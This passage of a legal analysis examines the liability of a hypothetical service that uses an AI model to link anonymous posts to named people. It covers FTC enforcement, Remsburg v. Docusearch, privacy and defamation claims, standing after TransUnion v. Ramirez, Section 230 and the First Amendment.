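The 2024 complaints also accused Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla of unfairly sorting people by sensitive characteristics. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted for both settlements but rejected those charges. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) compares the brokers to private investigators. An investigator may watch someone enter a church, conclude that they practise that religion, and sell the conclusion to a client, but may not hide a camera inside the church. In Ferguson's view,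 Section 5 likewise limits how companies obtain data but not what they conclude from it.

Ferguson's reasoning is the best argument available to the example integrator. The nurse's posts and the property records behind the address were public. If both were lawfully obtained, then by his reasoning the integrator could infer that the nurse had recently divorced and sell that conclusion. Ferguson also objects that no list of sensitive characteristics can be principled. The FTC's list included attendance at political protests, which are public, and left out gun ownership, which many people keep private.

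The analogy has limits, though. An investigator who follows one person to church has usually been paid to investigate that person, whereas an integrator can run thousands of searches at a few dollars each. Winmill relied on earlier decisions holding that new technology can make an intrusion different in kind. Ferguson's investigator also draws a correct conclusion, and the statement does not discuss a company that sells false conclusions like those in the Rite Aid case.

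Ferguson did support the charge about Mobilewalla's auction data. By keeping the data, the company broke its contracts with the auction exchanges. He wrote that breaking a contract does not by itself violate Section 5, but that these contracts also protected consumers from having their data linked to their identities and sold. The example integrator could face a similar charge if it collected posts from a website whose terms prohibit scraping, or sold screening reports under a data licence that bans them. An integrator that follows those terms would be much safer under the current chairman.

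### Orders to delete models

The FTC has sometimes required companies to destroy software built with wrongly obtained data. In 2021, after the FTC alleged that the photo app Everalbum had misled people about its facial recognition feature, the company agreed to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms built on data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. Rite Aid had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, tell third parties to do the same, and stop using facial recognition for security for five years.

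An order to delete both the data and any models trained on it deprives a company of the data's lasting benefit. A broker that only had to delete its records could keep a model trained on them.

Deletion would probably cover whatever the example integrator had built itself, such as an index of profiles, a scoring system tuned on past searches, or a version of an open-weight model that it had trained further. The integrator could not delete the hosted model, which belongs to the model provider. If the provider had trained that model on posts from the integrator, the FTC would have to proceed against the provider separately. No one can reliably remove one customer's posts from a trained model, so the provider might have to retrain it.

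The X-Mode and Gravy Analytics orders required the companies to delete old location data and products developed from it, although they could keep data that they de-identified or made non-sensitive. The Kochava order has no clause about deleting models. It gave the company 90 days to de-identify old location data or make it non-sensitive, except for data that people had consented to share. Kochava also had to tell recent customers about this requirement, but the order does not require them to delete anything. An integrator that had already trained a model on the data could apparently keep the model.

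The order defines de-identified data as information that nobody can reasonably link to a person, directly or indirectly. Models like those in the earlier experiments make that standard harder to meet.

### What an integrator inherits from its data seller

These cases mostly involve sensitive inferences, data collected without consent, and poor checks on buyers. Of these problems, the lack of consent affects the integrator most directly. Ferguson wrote that brokers cannot avoid liability "by turning a blind eye" to the likelihood that people never consented, although they need only take reasonable steps to check and are not liable every time they buy data collected without consent.

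What counts as reasonable depends on the record. If the address came from a county's property register, which needs no consent, the integrator would have little to check. If the data seller worked out the address from where a phone spends each night, the integrator should ask which app collected the location and what it told users. The Kochava order suggests the standard the FTC wants. It requires the subsidiary to assess each supplier within 30 days of a new agreement and then every year, keep the supplier's answers, and stop using location data if it cannot confirm consent.

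An integrator that had bought precise location data from Kochava in the previous two years would have received a copy of the order, so it could hardly claim afterward that it had no reason to ask questions.

An integrator that buys a sensitive label such as "pregnant" and puts it in a report is selling the data seller's guess. But the integrator itself makes the attribution and draws the conclusions from the posts, so it cannot blame the data seller for those.

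The integrator has a duty to check its buyers, but the data seller has overlapping duties. Federal regulators punished ChoicePoint for not knowing who its customers really were. A data seller that supplies the example integrator under a licence for identity checks, without asking about the 3,000 searches for private individuals, could be making the same mistake about the integrator's customers. Kochava's order also requires it to report to the FTC within 30 days of determining that a customer has shared Kochava's precise location data in breach of contract. If other data sellers accepted similar terms, they could have to report an integrator that resold their data in breach of its licence.

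### Money and current priorities

The ChoicePoint settlement would be hard to repeat against a company outside the FCRA. The FTC's complaint (2006) sought civil penalties under the FCRA because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for its first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act. The complaint also sought money for consumers, partly under Section 13(b) of that Act, but the Supreme Court unanimously held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that Section 13(b) does not authorise such payments. In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the FTC asks Congress to allow them again.

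The agency can still seek money through a slower process that starts with an administrative case, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Companies can also agree to pay, as Cox Media Group did. Otherwise, an integrator's first Section 5 case may cost it little beyond legal fees and new procedures, but violating the resulting order can bring large fines.

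Phone companies face a different regulator with stronger powers, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC, which had fined AT&T and Verizon over the sale of access to customers' locations, according to Techdirt. Because the FCC regulates telecommunications, it could act against a carrier that supplied a data seller but probably not against the integrator.

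In April 2026 testimony, the FTC listed privacy among its priorities, along with fraud, price transparency, subscriptions, ticket sales and the protection of children. It promised to address unlawful privacy practices "while promoting data-driven innovation". MLex found that the agency had filed few new privacy cases by mid-2026 compared with regulators in Texas and California. Ferguson told MLex that people would have "a hard time keeping up" with new cases in the second half of the year.

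Chairman Ferguson's opinion matters more than usual because the commission has been short of members. In 2025 it operated with two commissioners, both Republicans, instead of five, according to Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*. Ferguson's published views are consistent with a case about false accuracy claims or unverified consent but conflict with one that attacks inference from public posts.

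### Selling sensitive data to foreign adversaries

The FTC can seek fines for a first violation of the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 (PADFAA). The law prohibits data brokers from giving certain sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to any company those countries control. A company can count as controlled if it is headquartered in one of those countries or if owners there hold at least 20% of it.

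The FTC says the data covered includes health, financial, genetic, biometric and location data, as well as sexual behaviour, account passwords and government identity numbers. In February 2026, it sent warning letters to 13 data brokers, some of which had offered information about whether people served in the armed forces. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation.

Suppose the example integrator switches to a cheaper hosted model run by a company in China and sends it the nurse's posts, one of which mentions a medical condition. The statute covers sensitive data that someone could reasonably link to a person. The integrator would struggle to deny that the posts can be linked to the nurse, because it sells a service that links posts to people.

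The integrator's better defence is to argue that the Chinese model provider is a service provider because it only processes posts on instruction. According to Alston & Bird, a company is a data broker if, for valuable consideration, it makes data available that it did not collect directly from the people concerned, and the recipient is not acting as a service provider. This defence would be much weaker if the model provider kept the posts to train its own models.

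Even without training, the defence may fail because the service-provider exception is part of the definition of a data broker, and the integrator also sells reports to employers and landlords, who are not its service providers. If those sales make it a broker, the statute may forbid it to disclose sensitive data to a Chinese company, even one acting as its service provider. The integrator could argue that the exception should apply to each transfer separately. The risk is large for a small business. If 100 of its 10,000 searches sent covered data to China, and each counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be about $5.3 million.

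Running a Chinese open-weight model on American computers would avoid this problem as long as no data went back to the developer, because the statute concerns who receives the data, not who trained the model. The statute would also apply if a customer controlled by one of the four countries bought a report containing covered data, so the integrator has another reason to find out who its customers are.

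A Justice Department rule that took effect in 2025 also restricts transfers to these and some other countries, but generally only above certain volumes. The threshold for health data is 10,000 people, so the example service would rarely reach it. PADFAA has no minimum, so one post about one person could be enough.

Neither set of rules gives the nurse a right to sue. However, Venable's *Data Brokers and Their Partners Navigate New Compliance Regimes* (2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers are exploring claims tied to the federal rules on foreign data transfers. An integrator's choice of model provider could therefore also become evidence in a private lawsuit.

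## Claims the identified person can bring

Apart from the FCRA, the laws covered so far mostly leave enforcement to regulators, who may never hear about an individual dangerous or faulty report. The person named in the report can also sue, but which claims are available depends heavily on whether it was accurate.

In one case, a stranger obsessed with the anonymous account of the nurse near Dayton buys a report that correctly gives the nurse's name and address, and starts following the nurse home from work. In another, a landlord submits a local account whose owner boasts about leaving a previous flat with three months' rent unpaid. The model wrongly names an applicant for the landlord's flat as the account's owner, and the landlord turns the applicant down.

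### Selling an address to a stalker

The nurse's best precedent is *Remsburg v. Docusearch, Inc.* (2003), from the New Hampshire Supreme Court. In July 1999, Liam Youens asked Docusearch, an online investigation service, for Amy Boyer's date of birth. Over the next six weeks he also bought her Social Security number, home address and work address, paying $204 after a refund. Docusearch got the Social Security number from a credit reporting agency. A subcontractor got the work address by phoning Boyer and lying about who was calling and why. In October, Youens drove to Boyer's workplace, shot her dead as she left, and killed himself. He had kept a website with references to stalking and killing her.

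Boyer's estate sued in federal court, and the judge asked the state's highest court whether an information broker owes any duty to the person whose details it sells. That court started from the general rule that people do not have to protect strangers from crime, because they can usually assume that others will obey the law. It then applied an exception for defendants whose own conduct creates "an especial temptation and opportunity for criminal misconduct". Such a defendant does not need to have foreseen the exact crime.

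The court found stalking foreseeable because stalkers sometimes use investigators to find their victims, and it cited an estimate that about a million women and 371,000 men were stalked in the United States each year. It found identity theft foreseeable too. A broker must therefore take reasonable care when disclosing someone's personal information to a client, especially if it does not know the client or the client's purpose. The example integrator's 3,000 searches for private individuals fit this description quite well.

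The ruling established a duty, but left open whether Docusearch had been careless and whether its carelessness had led to Boyer's death. According to UNH Magazine's *Alumni Profiles*, Docusearch argued that the work address was incidental because Youens already knew where Boyer lived. The integrator could not make this argument, because the nurse's stalker knew only an anonymous account until the report supplied the nurse's name.

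Docusearch also argued that nobody could expect an investigator to search courthouse records for every client. Youens' record contained only two misdemeanour complaints, both dismissed. The argument against searching was stronger in 1999 than it would be for an integrator whose searches cost a few dollars each. The integrator would struggle to explain why it could not afford to check the customer who bought the nurse's information. Many stalkers would still pass such a check, so a jury might decide that reasonable care meant leaving out the home address.

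*Remsburg* is binding only on questions of New Hampshire law, and no established line of decisions elsewhere seems to apply the same duty to data brokers. Ohio courts usually look for a special relationship before they hold one person responsible for another's crime. The nurse could answer that the integrator created the danger by selling the report, rather than merely failing to stop a crime. That argument seems persuasive, but an Ohio judge could reject it.

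Many states restrict negligence claims when the only harm is fear or moving costs, rather than a death like Boyer's. If the nurse moves house before the stalker attacks, the claim may be harder to win.

The data seller's position resembles that of Docusearch's subcontractor, who had no contact with Youens and did not know why he wanted the address. The court did not decide whether the subcontractor owed Boyer anything. A data seller could argue that it relied on the integrator to vet customers, but this would be less convincing if the seller knew that the integrator sold to anyone with a credit card.

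### Privacy claims over public facts

American law divides invasion of privacy into four torts, or civil wrongs, none of which was designed for a company that combines public facts. They are intrusion upon seclusion, public disclosure of private facts, appropriation of a name or likeness, and false light.

Intrusion requires the defendant to have pried into something private. In *Remsburg*, the court held that a Social Security number could qualify, because people may reasonably expect it to stay private even though they must sometimes disclose it. A work address could not qualify if the public could see the person working there. The court quoted a Louisiana decision that people have "no reasonable expectation of privacy as to our identity" or as to where they live and work.

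An integrator would certainly quote that line, but it concerned people who commute in plain view, and the nurse had hidden the one fact that the integrator worked out. The integrator inferred that fact from posts anyone could read, so for the nurse's claim to succeed, a court would have to accept that analysing public material can itself be an intrusion.

The Supreme Court gave that idea some support in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), when it recognised a privacy interest in a compiled criminal record even though the events in it had been public at scattered courthouses and police stations. However, the case was about whether the government had to release the record under freedom-of-information law, so it does not give the nurse a claim against a company.

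Public disclosure of private facts usually requires publicity, meaning communication to the public at large or to enough people that the fact is bound to become public. The integrator told only one customer. The tort would fit better if the stalker posted the report online, but the nurse's claim would then be mainly against the stalker.

The New Hampshire court also rejected the appropriation claim. That tort protects the value of a person's reputation or prestige, for example when a company uses someone's name in an advertisement. An investigator who sells an address profits from the information itself, and Boyer's reputation did not affect the price.

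The estate's claim over the phone call fared better. New Hampshire's consumer protection statute bans business practices that cause confusion about who someone represents, and the court held that the person deceived could sue even though they had bought nothing. If an integrator's AI agent messaged the nurse while posing as a recruiter, the nurse could have the same kind of claim. An integrator that only reads public pages would not face this claim.

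### Being blamed for someone else's posts

The applicant has a more traditional claim in defamation, which requires a false statement of fact about a person, communicated to someone else, that damages the person's reputation. A private individual must usually also prove that the defendant was at least negligent. One recipient is enough, so giving the report to the landlord counts as publication.

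The report is false because the applicant did not write the posts it attributes to them, and damaging because landlords avoid people who boast about unpaid rent. If the posts had been about hiking, the error would probably not be defamatory. So only some of the roughly 220 people whom the service wrongly names to landlords each year would have a defamation claim.

An integrator might try to protect itself by writing "likely match". TransUnion made a similar change after Sandra Cortez sued it in 2005. The company had told a car dealership that Cortez, born in 1944, matched a person with a similar name, born in 1971, on a US Treasury list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A jury awarded her $50,000 in actual damages and $750,000 in punitive damages, and the trial judge cut the punitive award to $100,000. TransUnion then required an exact match of first and last names and called the result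 a "potential match", but still did not compare birth dates.

In the next lawsuit, *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), TransUnion argued that "potential match" was not technically false. The Supreme Court majority replied that the harm of being called a potential terrorist is closely related to the harm of being called a terrorist. The Court was deciding whether people could sue in federal court under the FCRA, so the ruling does not establish that a hedged label is defamatory. Still, a landlord choosing among several tenants may treat "likely" much like "certain".

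To prove negligence, the applicant could point to the integrator's loose cutoff, or to its failure to check whether the applicant lived in the city when the posts were written. Besides Section 230, which shields online services from being treated as the publisher of other people's content, the integrator would have two main defenses. First, many states give some protection to statements made in good faith to someone with a legitimate interest in them, such as a landlord asking about a tenant. Second, if the integrator is a consumer reporting agency, the FCRA's partial immunity would block many defamation and negligence claims unless the company acted with malice or intent to injure. The applicant might then have to rely mainly on the accuracy duty.

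False light covers false impressions that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person, even if they do not damage anyone's reputation. It could cover some invented details about a person's private life. But it generally requires wide publicity, which a report to one landlord lacks, so the claim is more realistic against a people-search site that publishes a false profile on the open web. Many courts also require proof that the defendant knew of the falsehood or was reckless about it. Some states, including Texas and Florida, do not recognise the tort.

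### New Jersey's Daniel's Law

Several statutes avoid these problems by setting a minimum payment for each violation. One is Daniel's Law, which New Jersey passed after a disgruntled lawyer killed a federal judge's son at the family's home in 2020. The killer found the address on people-search sites, according to *Court strikes down West Virginia law* (Smalley, 2026).

Daniel's Law lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and their immediate families tell a company to stop disclosing their home address or unpublished phone number. A company that does not comply within ten business days owes at least $1,000 for each violation (Wildstein, 2026, *N.J. Supreme Court says Daniel’s Law imposes liability without proof of fault*). The nurse would be covered only if an immediate family member held one of these jobs.

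Few people would hire a lawyer for a $1,000 claim, so the company Atlas Data Privacy sues on behalf of many officials at once. Tens of thousands have signed up, and Atlas has filed hundreds of lawsuits, according to Klein Moynihan's *Managing Partner David Klein Weighs In*.

The data brokers argue that the law violates the First Amendment. A federal trial court disagreed, and they appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey. The Third Circuit asked the New Jersey Supreme Court what mental state the law requires. In *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC*, decided on August 12, 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously answered that someone seeking actual damages does not have to prove any mental state. Klein Moynihan explains that other parts of the statute do mention a mental state, and that the original 2020 version included such a requirement.

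That answer helps the officials only if the law survives. In Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say*, First Amendment experts said the ruling had probably doomed the law, because a law that punishes speech without requiring fault is harder to defend. Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal* reports that the Third Circuit was still considering the question on September 18, when it refused to pause the exchange of evidence in the cases.

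On October 27, another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, struck down West Virginia's version. Smalley reports that officials there could sue without first asking a company to remove anything, and that the law had no knowledge requirement. New Jersey's law also lacks a knowledge requirement, but it gives companies ten business days to act on a removal request before they can be sued. A company that ignores a request for that long can hardly claim that the lawsuit surprised it, so the West Virginia ruling does not settle the New Jersey case. In April, a federal court had also upheld New Jersey's law as applied to fundraising firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel’s Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026).

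For the example service, the request is the practical obstacle, because an official can write to well-known people-search sites but probably has not heard of the integrator. The law therefore puts more pressure on data sellers than on the integrator. If a data seller removes an officer's address and the integrator's model finds it elsewhere on the web, the integrator may owe nothing until the officer contacts it directly.

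### Driving records

The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 covers far more people. Congress passed it after a stalker killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer. The stalker had got her address through an investigator who used California motor vehicle records. A person can sue anyone who knowingly obtains, discloses or uses their personal information from a motor vehicle record for a purpose the statute does not permit. A court can award at least $2,500.

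Satisfying a stranger's curiosity is not a permitted purpose. A business may use the records to verify information that the person submitted to it, but the nurse submitted nothing to the integrator. The statute also requires resellers to keep records for five years of each recipient and its permitted purposes, which could help the nurse trace a sale.

The main difficulty is proving where the address came from. If the data seller copied it from a property register, the Act does not apply, even if the motor vehicle department holds the same address. Because brokers buy from one another, the nurse may need a court order to find out the original source.

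### Names used as advertisements

People-search sites often show part of a profile, called a teaser, for free and charge for the rest. Teasers have led to a series of lawsuits under right-of-publicity laws, which restrict the commercial use of someone's identity without consent. The New Hampshire court's reasoning on appropriation does not protect teasers, because they use a person's name to advertise a subscription.

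The largest recent example is *Kellman v. Spokeo*, filed in 2021. The plaintiffs said Spokeo used their names and addresses in teasers to sell subscriptions. A judge certified classes in California and Ohio totalling 275,000 people, according to Morgan & Morgan's *Plaintiffs reach $10M settlement with data aggregator Spokeo* (2026). In 2026, the parties proposed a $10 million settlement that also covers people in Alabama, Illinois, Indiana, Louisiana, Nevada, South Dakota and Washington.

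Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* describes nine separate state funds in the Spokeo settlement. If 10% of eligible people file claims, they could each receive from tens of dollars to more than $1,000, depending on the state. The settlement's injunction would also stop Spokeo from showing the full names and home addresses of the people it covers on certain purchase and payment pages, but Spokeo could continue to sell their profiles.

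The state laws set minimum damages starting at about $750 per person. At that rate, the 275,000 people in the two certified classes alone could have claimed about $206 million, so Spokeo settled for a small fraction of its possible liability. Other plaintiffs have received less. In a settlement approved in March 2026, LexisNexis agreed to keep Illinois class members' information out of free trials. The settlement also included $2,500 for each of two class representatives and $492,500 for legal fees and costs, according to Mealey's *Final Approval Granted For Injunctive Settlement In PII Free Trial Case* (2026).

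The example integrator would face this claim if it showed customers "We found a match: J. Smith, Dayton" and asked for payment to reveal the rest. Ohio is one of the nine states, so the nurse could probably sue. But the integrator could avoid the claim by removing the preview, and still sell the same report. These laws give many people a claim over the advertisement, but a claim over the sale that led the stalker to the nurse's door would need a different legal basis.

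### Standing and the unsent report

A minimum payment is useful only if a court will hear the case. Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so a plaintiff needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), Thomas Robins complained that his Spokeo profile wrongly described him as married, well off and employed, with a graduate degree. The Supreme Court held that violating a statute does not automatically injure someone. An intangible harm generally has to resemble one that American courts have traditionally recognised, although it need not be identical. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court, which decided that Robins had standing to sue.

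*Ramirez* made the test stricter. In 2011, a car salesman refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because, according to TransUnion's report, his name was on the Treasury list. Ramirez sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files, and a jury awarded each of them more than $7,300. An appeals court reduced the total from over $60 million to about $40 million.

The two sides had agreed that TransUnion sent reports on only 1,853 of these people to businesses during the seven months covered by the class definition. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that those 1,853 had suffered a harm similar to defamation and could seek damages for TransUnion's careless procedures. The other 6,332 could not, because the majority considered their files similar to a defamatory letter left in its writer's desk drawer. At the reduced award, removing them would cut the total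 to about $9 million.

Justice Thomas objected in dissent that Congress had given people a personal right to accurate files, and that violating such a right should be enough. This seems a fair objection, because the FCRA's accuracy duty is meant to prevent errors before they reach anyone. But the majority's rule is the law, and it divides the example service's errors as follows:

| What happened to the wrong name | Federal damages claim over its accuracy? |
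|---|---|
| The integrator sold it to the landlord | Yes, if the report was misleading and damaging |
| The integrator finished the report, but the customer cancelled | Probably not |
| The model considered the name, but the cutoff rejected it | Probably not |
| The integrator sent the name to the data seller as a query | Probably not |
| A label such as "unreliable" stayed in the integrator's database | Probably not, until someone outside receives it |

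The query is the least certain of these, because the name leaves the company. However, it normally contains only a name, age and city, which don't damage anyone's reputation. The *Ramirez* majority also rejected, in a footnote, the plaintiffs' argument that TransUnion had published the alerts to its own staff and to the firms that printed its letters. A query that passes between computers without anyone reading it looks even less like publication.

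The integrator therefore has a legal reason to use the stricter cutoff. At the matching test's rates, this would keep about 550 wrong names a year out of customers' reports. Those people normally could not claim damages in federal court, which seems reasonable if nobody outside the company ever sees their names.

Limiting standing to people whose reports were sent to a third party is harder to defend when the company controls the evidence. The 6,332 class members argued that TransUnion had probably sent out many of their reports during the rest of the 46-month period covered by their claims. The majority called the argument serious but said the plaintiffs had to prove it. An applicant suing the integrator would need its delivery logs or a copy of the report from the landlord. An integrator that kept no logs might be harder to sue, but if it were a consumer reporting agency, it would have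 trouble meeting its FCRA duties without them.

People whose reports have not been disclosed can seek an injunction if the risk of disclosure is imminent and substantial. The 6,332 class members in TransUnion v. Ramirez whose files were not disclosed had no evidence that anyone was about to request them. A person could make a stronger case against an integrator that saved its guesses and reused them whenever a customer submitted the same account. The majority also left open the possibility of a claim by someone who suffers a separate injury, such as emotional harm, from knowing about the risk, but most people would not know that the integrator had stored their name.

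The nurse's standing cannot rest on defamation, because the report was correct. Physical injury and the cost of moving clearly count as harms. If the nurse learns of the sale before the stalker does anything, the closest traditional harm is disclosure of private information, which *Ramirez* lists as a possible basis for standing. The integrator would reply that the facts were public and that it told only one person. These objections weaken the privacy tort claims, and they could also defeat standing in federal court.

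People can also bring FCRA claims in state courts, which Article III does not bind. Some states have similar injury requirements, but others require less. The applicant whose report never left the integrator's database might therefore be able to sue in some state courts but not in federal court.

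## Defences: immunity for third-party content and free speech

Against a plaintiff with standing and a good claim, an integrator would probably raise two defences, either of which could remove its liability altogether. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services when other people supplied the harmful content. The First Amendment limits how far any law can punish a company for distributing information, especially true information. The defences are awkward to combine because the integrator would be arguing that the report is both someone else's content and its own protected speech.

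### The three requirements for immunity

Congress passed Section 230 after a New York court held that an online message board had become liable for its users' defamatory posts by deleting some distasteful ones. Critics objected that a board could avoid liability simply by never moderating anything. Hartz (2009), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc*, sets out what a company must show to claim immunity:

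1. It provides or uses an "interactive computer service", such as a website.
2. The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. "Another information content provider" supplied that information.

The integrator should meet the first requirement if it delivers reports through a website. In the Accusearch case, the FTC argued that a site must let its users interact with each other. The court was reluctant to accept this, because the statute requires only that several users can reach a server.

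The third requirement is the main source of difficulty. A content provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information, so several companies can be content providers for the same sentence. A company that is even partly responsible for a sentence has no immunity for it.

### Buying phone records to order

Accusearch ran Abika.com, a website that sold personal information in categories such as "Romantic Preferences" and "Rumors". From 2003 to 2006, it also advertised call records for any phone number. Accusearch sent each order to an outside researcher, who returned the results to Accusearch and never dealt with customers. Federal law generally barred phone companies from disclosing these records without consent, so getting them almost always required somebody to break the law or deceive the phone company.

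When the FTC sued, Accusearch replied that the records came from phone companies and researchers. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this defence. Judge Hartz reasoned that "develop" can mean making something usable when it was only potentially available, as chemicals bring out the hidden image on photographic film, so Accusearch had developed the records by exposing them.

On that reading alone, nearly every website would count as developing whatever it publishes. The court therefore held that a company is not responsible unless it specifically encourages whatever makes the content offensive, just as someone who builds a highway is not responsible for the bank robber who escapes on it. Accusearch had ordered and paid for the records that the law protected, so it lost its immunity and had to give up almost $200,000 in profits.

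Accusearch had relied on an earlier case, *Ben Ezra*, in which America Online bought stock prices from a vendor and published some wrong ones. America Online kept its immunity because it had not solicited the errors and had asked the vendor to correct them. The two cases suggest that a buyer is responsible for what it ordered but not for mistakes it did nothing to encourage.

In *Roommates.com Infects the Tenth Circuit*, Goldman doubted that many people would mind the result in Accusearch, but warned that the opinion's loose wording could remove protection from online retailers that republish other people's content.

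### Rewriting court records

The business in *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data, L.P.* (Richardson, 2022) is closer to the example. According to the complaint, Public Data acquired criminal, court, voting and driving records, put them into its own format and sold 50 million searches and reports a year. When Robert McBride applied for a job, the employer bought a report suggesting that he had been convicted of every offence listed, although prosecutors had dropped several of the charges. McBride did not get the job, and learned of the errors only by suing the employer.

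The case reached the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and four nearby states. Morrison Foerster's *Fourth Circuit Addresses Whether the CDA Bars Fair Credit Reporting Act Claims* describes the court as the first federal appeals court to consider whether Section 230 blocks FCRA claims. All four claims survived, for two different reasons.

Two of the claims did not treat Public Data as a publisher. Richardson held that a claim does this only if liability depends on sending information to third parties and on that information's content being improper. One was about refusing to show people their own files, which involves no third party. The other was about failing to get an employer's certification, or to give the employer a summary of people's rights, which does not depend on improper content.

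The other two claims concerned accuracy. The court did not decide whether these claims treated Public Data as a publisher, because it found that Public Data might have supplied the errors itself. The company had allegedly removed the outcomes of criminal charges and added its own misleading summaries. A company loses immunity if it goes beyond ordinary editing and contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

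The court had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true, and they had not yet proved any of them. The court did not decide whether Public Data was a consumer reporting agency.

Goldman (2022) argues in *Fourth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Zeran and Section 230* that the Fourth Circuit's decision seems to overwrite core parts of *Zeran v. America Online*. In that 1997 case, the same court barred lawsuits over a publisher's editorial decisions, including whether to "alter" content. The criticism has some merit, because a summary is an alteration. But it would be odd to protect a company that turns a true record into a false one, because the record's author never made the false statement.

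Courts also disagree about algorithms that select content without rewriting it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit treated TikTok's recommendations as its own speech, which Section 230 did not protect. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Facebook's algorithm for choosing which posts to show.

### A record, a summary and an inference

A single report from the example service can contain material the integrator copied, material the model rewrote, and conclusions nobody had stated before. A court would have to consider each separately.

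| Output | Example of an error | Likely source of the error | Immunity for the integrator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker record passed on unchanged | The data seller's file lists a conviction that never happened | Data seller or its supplier | Plausible |
| Model's summary of a record | The record says "charge dismissed", but the summary omits this | Integrator and model | Unlikely |
| New inference | The model names the wrong nurse as the author of the posts | Integrator and model | Very unlikely |

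A record that the integrator passes on unchanged resembles the stock prices in the America Online case. The integrator ordered a criminal record but didn't ask for false information, and it could use that to defend a defamation claim. If it were a consumer reporting agency, it would still have to show people their files and get certifications from employers. And if it ordered a driving record merely to satisfy a customer's curiosity, the order itself would look more like Accusearch's.

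An integrator also effectively changes a record by attaching it to the wrong person. If a namesake's genuine conviction appears under the nurse's name, the integrator's match has made the data seller's true record false. If the data seller chose the match, the data seller made the record false instead. The estimated 67 or so mismatched reports a year discussed earlier would probably receive no immunity.

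The plaintiffs in the Public Data case argued that, for immunity to apply, information must be "provided" to internet users, not just to the company that runs the site. The Fourth Circuit did not need to decide this. If a later court agreed, data sellers across the industry might lose immunity even for true copies of courthouse records, because a clerk who files a conviction is not supplying content for a website.

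When a model summarises a record, the court would ask whether the error was already in the original. A model that faithfully condenses a false record may only be editing it, but one that drops the word "dismissed" from an accurate record has created a false impression. The integrator would need to keep the original record alongside the summary to show where the error arose.

The inference linking the posts to a name is the hardest part to defend, because neither source supplied it. The account holder wrote the posts but deliberately left out their name, and the data seller supplied an address but no information about the posts. Section 230 would therefore probably not protect the integrator for any of the roughly 740 wrong names a year in the earlier estimate.

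If the integrator sells a correct name to a stalker, the problem is different because nothing in the report is false. The Accusearch decision helps the nurse more here, since the integrator's customers pay it to expose what the nurse had hidden. The integrator could answer that a federal statute protected phone records, while no general statute makes an anonymous poster's identity confidential. But it would still have created the attribution, so it could hardly call itself a neutral conduit.

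The nurse might also avoid the question by suing over the integrator's failure to check its customer. Under the Fourth Circuit's test, that claim may not depend on improper content. The Tenth Circuit might disagree, because Hartz thought Accusearch's liability depended on publishing the phone records, although the court decided the case on other grounds.

### Whether the integrator can blame the model

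An integrator might argue that the model provider is the other content provider. The integrator asked a hosted model for a name, received a wrong one and passed it on, much as America Online passed on wrong prices.

This is the best immunity argument for inferences, but the facts of the example weaken it. Accusearch also used outside researchers and was still denied immunity. The integrator selected the posts, wrote the instructions and set the cutoff for giving a name, knowing that some of the names would be wrong. America Online made no such decision about how many false prices to accept. A company that forwarded a model's answers, with no instructions or cutoff of its own, would have a somewhat better case.

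No federal appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers text written by a language model. In 2023, during the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Gorsuch suggested that the statute would not protect AI output that goes beyond choosing or digesting existing content. The Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that year to deny immunity in claims over generative AI, but Congress did not pass it.

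### The case for a right to sell true facts

If immunity fails, the integrator can turn to the First Amendment. Its lawyers would probably start with *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 Supreme Court case. Pharmacies were selling records of which doctors prescribed which drugs, and drug companies used the records to tailor their sales pitches. Vermont banned the sale and use of these records for marketing without the doctor's consent, but still let researchers and others use them.

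The Court struck down the law by six votes to three because it burdened speech based on its content (marketing) and its speakers (drug companies). The majority also wrote that creating and distributing information counts as speech. A data broker could therefore argue that a ban on selling a database needs the same kind of justification as a ban on selling a book.

Older decisions specifically protect the publication of true facts. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court overturned damages against a newspaper that had published a rape victim's name, which its reporter had copied from a police report in a sheriff's pressroom. The Court held that a state may punish the publication of lawfully obtained, truthful information about a matter of public significance only to serve a need "of the highest order". In 2010, the Fourth Circuit relied on this line of cases to protect a privacy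 campaigner who had posted Virginia land records containing officials' Social Security numbers.

These cases give the integrator a serious argument when its report is correct. Anyone could read the nurse's posts and look up the address in a property register. A landlord is free to read both, work out who wrote the posts and tell a friend, and it is not obvious why a company should lose that freedom because it does the same work faster.

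Naming anonymous authors is also a normal part of journalism. In 2013, *The Sunday Times* used a computer analysis of writing style to help show that J.K. Rowling had published a crime novel under a pseudonym. A statute that banned attribution outright would apply to the newspaper as well as the integrator.

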